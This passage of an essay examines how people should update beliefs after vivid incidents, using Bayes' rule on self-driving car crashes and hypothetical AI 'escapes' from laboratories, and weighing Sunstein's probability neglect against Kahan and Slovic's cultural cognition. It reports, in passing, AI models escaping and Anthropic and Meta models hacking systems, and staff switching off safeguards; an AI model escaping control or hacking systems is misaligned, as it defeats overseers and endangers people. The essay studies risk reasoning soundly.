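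Alexander himself makes exceptions. He thinks a large change of mind is right when an event exposes a flaw in someone's whole model, when they had considered it nearly impossible, or when it reveals how a particular person or group behaves. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten adds that most people have never formed a model of how often laboratories leak. A proven leak would be a new kind of news to them, so a very large change of mind need not be irrational. They are in the same position as the newcomer in the crash example.

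Over-learning from single events can also make people swing between opposite lessons. Alexander, who belongs to the effective altruism movement, recalls that after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, a donor to the movement, people advised the movement to challenge a suspect chief executive early, even without proof. After OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove Sam Altman, they advised it to accuse nobody without proof. Each lesson was reasonable for the case that prompted it but poor as a general rule.

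The philosopher Joe Carlsmith starts from the same rule but has the opposite worry, that people will be too calm beforehand. Someone who expects a future event to frighten them should already be partly frightened. In his example, a person thinks there is an 80% chance that a future model will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of doom at 50% if they saw such a model and at 10% if they didn't, so their estimate today should be 42%. Many people in that position would say 10%, because the distant model doesn't feel real.

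He made this mistake himself. In a report, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that suitably advanced systems would exist by then at 65%, which implied a risk of only about 8% once the systems existed. When he imagined facing them, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant, and he decided that 5% had been too low.

If Carlsmith is right, a sudden jump in someone's estimate of the danger after a foreseeable incident shows that something was wrong, but not whether they are overestimating the danger now or underestimated it for years. In general he trusts the judgement of his future self, who will have seen more. His counterexample is a nervous flyer, who knows that their estimate of a crash will shoot up on the plane but shouldn't raise it beforehand. He admits that trusting his future self is a judgement call, and the case for it is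 weakest when that future self has just read something terrifying.

A reasonable person can even expect to become more worried. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which a boat is on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill, and there is a sign a mile downstream only if there is no waterfall. The risk of death is 8% at first and will probably rise to 10% after a mile, because there will probably be no sign. Someone who doubts that advanced AI is dangerous, but expects it to arrive, should likewise become slightly more worried as it gets closer. A rise from 8% to 50% would need much more explanation.

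Alexander thinks an event may matter a great deal even if it teaches informed people nothing, because it lets people who already agreed act together. He thinks the accusations against the film producer Harvey Weinstein worked this way, since insiders already knew about abuse in Hollywood. The debate over warning shots is partly about whether AI incidents can do the same.

### When only the dramatic cases make the news

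Both examples assumed that the person learned of the incident in an unbiased way. In practice, people hear about crashes and escapes but rarely about the miles and tests in which nothing went wrong.

In the car example, if three companies each drove 10 million miles and one company's car killed someone, a reader who follows only the company in the news would estimate 2.7 deaths per 100 million miles. A reader who believes the three systems are much alike should also count the other two companies' miles, which lowers the estimate to 3 deaths in 130 million miles, or 2.3 per 100 million.

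The effect on the escape example is larger. A ratio of 10 was right for one laboratory chosen in advance. Suppose instead that 100 laboratories are running such systems and the press reports the worst thing that happens at any of them. The chance of at least one escape in a year is 99.4% if the systems often escape and 39.4% if they seldom do. The ratio is only about 2.5, so a reader who learns just that an escape has happened somewhere should raise their probability that the systems often escape from 20% to about 39%.

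If the reader knew that exactly one of the 100 laboratories had an escape, the news should be reassuring. A single escape is about ten times likelier if escapes are rare than if they are common, since common escapes would have produced about five. The reader's belief that escapes are common should then fall to about 2.5%. The same headline can therefore justify a belief of 71%, 39% or 2.5%, depending on how many other laboratories there are and whether they would have reported an escape.

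Alexander makes a similar argument about scandals. If he assumes that 1,000 people in a community of 10,000 have sexually harassed someone, one more reported case adds nothing to what he already assumed. Since every community has such cases, people who want to damage a particular community can publicise its cases more.

Companies' silence biases the total in the other direction. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed hacks by their own models. These disclosures added incidents to the count and showed that the earlier silence had not meant that nothing was happening. A reader who had counted that silence as 98 or 99 laboratories without incidents would have had to redo the calculation.

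### Whether public reactions are mistakes

Sunstein argues that the public often errs because, when a risk arouses strong feelings, people attend to how bad the outcome would be and hardly at all to how likely it is. He calls this probability neglect.

Sunstein's clearest evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to avoid taking part in a study. Some faced a chance of losing $20. Their median payment was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. Others faced a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and their median payment rose only from $7 to $10. In another study he cites, people offered the same average insurance premium against risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million.

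Sunstein acknowledges that most of these payments were hypothetical. He also suggests a less damning explanation for how people respond to small risks, which is that few know what to make of 1 in 100,000 on its own. And he allows that focusing on the worst case may be sensible when nobody can put a probability on a danger. That exception could cover much of the worry about advanced AI, where informed participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project ended with medians of 0.12% and 20%.

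Probability neglect could limit how much later findings reassure people. Sunstein describes people as sorting risks into "safe" and "unsafe", and paying far more to remove the last bit of a risk than to reduce a larger one by the same amount. Someone who thinks like this would treat 71% and 33% alike, since both are unsafe, and only a finding that removed the danger altogether would calm them. Sunstein also cites studies in which discussing a tiny risk made people more concerned, even though most of what they heard was trustworthy assurance that the risk was tiny.

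Sunstein concludes that governments should protect their decisions from the fears that vivid incidents raise. In *The Laws of Fear*, a 2001 review of Paul Slovic's work, he argued that sensible law follows statistical evidence rather than ordinary people. In a 2005 book of almost the same title, he proposed giving more power to expert agencies that are insulated from politics and weigh costs against benefits. But because fear is unpleasant and leads to wasteful precautions, he would accept some regulation just to reduce it, if the relief were worth the cost. He also thinks vivid cases can help. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he notes that people protect themselves better when reminded of times when things went wrong, and he treats neglect of a real danger as no less serious than panic.

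Slovic interprets the gap between experts and the public differently. In *Perception of risk*, he argued that experts largely equate risk with expected deaths, while ordinary people also consider other things, such as whether a danger is controllable. On his view, these are legitimate concerns that expert assessments leave out, even when people get the numbers wrong.

Signal value is one of those concerns, and the two worked examples show why giving weight to it is not simply a mistake. An expert who counts deaths is doing the first calculation, while a member of the public who asks what the accident reveals is doing something like the second. A count of deaths would have shown nothing wrong at Three Mile Island, but the investigators' criticism of the plant and its regulator supported people who had taken the accident as a warning about how the industry was run. The same reasoning obliges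 them to reconsider when the cause turns out not to be what they assumed, and a richer idea of risk is only an advantage if people use the findings.

Neither account explains why people so often disagree with each other about risk. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005), a review of Sunstein's book, proposes that people form beliefs about risk that fit the kind of society they prefer, which it calls cultural cognition. *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (Kahan, 2005) describes three rival views. In the first, ordinary people on the whole weigh risks rationally, and in Sunstein's, they weigh them badly. In Kahan's, they mainly take the position that best expresses their values, such as equality or respect for authority, rather than weigh risks. He argues that scientists may know better how many people a hazard kills but have no special competence to say which vision of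 society the law should express.

Kahan offers Sunstein an ironic defence. He argues that talking only about costs and benefits hides the conflict over values, which may keep the law out of a divisive contest in which each side tries to have its way of life officially endorsed. He is uncertain whether this is good enough.

Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that cultural cognition is a product of limited reasoning and not an alternative to it. People get some of their factual beliefs from those around them, and a belief acquired that way can be as wrong as any other. He wrote that officials should respect people's values, but that it is "hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact". Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that a genuine commitment to democracy forbids dismissing culturally shaped perceptions of risk as products of limited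 reasoning, and that experts' assessments are full of cultural values too.

Kahan and his collaborators spent the next ten years testing whether Sunstein was right about the cause, and Kahan reviews the results in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016). The people who scored highest on tests of careful reasoning were the most divided over climate change, fracking and concealed handguns. If limited reasoning had produced these disputes, those people should have agreed most with one another and with the experts.

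In one experiment, his team gave people a table of figures from an invented study and asked what it showed. When the study was about a skin cream, people who were better with numbers were more often right, whatever their politics. When the study was about gun control and crime, the reasoning required was the same, but skill with numbers helped mainly when the correct answer supported their side.

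This is good evidence against Sunstein's diagnosis, and it weakens the case for his remedy, since careful thinkers in an agency could be as partisan as anyone else. It is weaker evidence that the beliefs deserve the same respect as values, because the table had a correct answer and some people got it wrong.

Bayes' rule helps separate the factual question from the question of values. Whether an escape justifies 33% or 71% is a factual question, and politics shouldn't affect the answer. Whether a 33% chance is tolerable, and who should pay to reduce it, depends on values, and experts have no special claim to decide that. Kahan's findings suggest that people's values affect their answers to the factual question too. How strongly this applies to AI incidents is unclear, because his studies dealt with issues that already divided Americans sharply. It may apply more with time, because liberals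 and conservatives have grown further apart on AI since 2023.

### The machine and the company

The same finding can make an AI system look less dangerous and the people who ran it look more careless. Suppose the person in the escape example also thought there was a 30% chance that the laboratory was careless. Investigators then report that its staff switched off the safeguards and then left the system unwatched, which is four times as likely at a careless laboratory as at a careful one. The person's belief that such systems often escape should fall from 71% to 33%, while their belief that the laboratory is careless should rise from 30% to 63%. It would therefore be reasonable for them to become less worried about AI and more hostile to the company.

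Switching off safeguards is normal in some tests, since a developer may want to know what a model could do without them. On its own, it is weak evidence of carelessness. Leaving the test network open to the internet, or dismissing an alert, is stronger evidence. In the Hugging Face case, most of the stronger evidence came in August, so readers had reason to trust OpenAI less then, even if they thought the models had behaved much as expected.

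This also makes belief echoes harder to identify, because distrust that remains after an exoneration may rest on something new the investigators found. The Spring investigation gave people little new reason to distrust Tesla, so someone whose only complaint against the company was the constable's story should have dropped it. At Tempe the NTSB also criticised Uber, so a person could reasonably partly excuse the car and trust the company less than before.

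The Cruise crash separates the two questions most clearly. The law firm's report on how Cruise had dealt with regulators contained little that would change an estimate of how well the cars drove, but it did give reason to trust Cruise's own statements less. Suppose a company reports only half of its serious crashes. Ten million miles with no reported crash then provide only as much evidence as 5 million miles with full reporting. Someone whose prior belief is equivalent to having seen 2 crashes in 100 million miles should lower their estimate to 1.9 per 100 million, not 1.8. Dishonesty about one crash therefore makes every year without a reported crash less reassuring, including the years before it.
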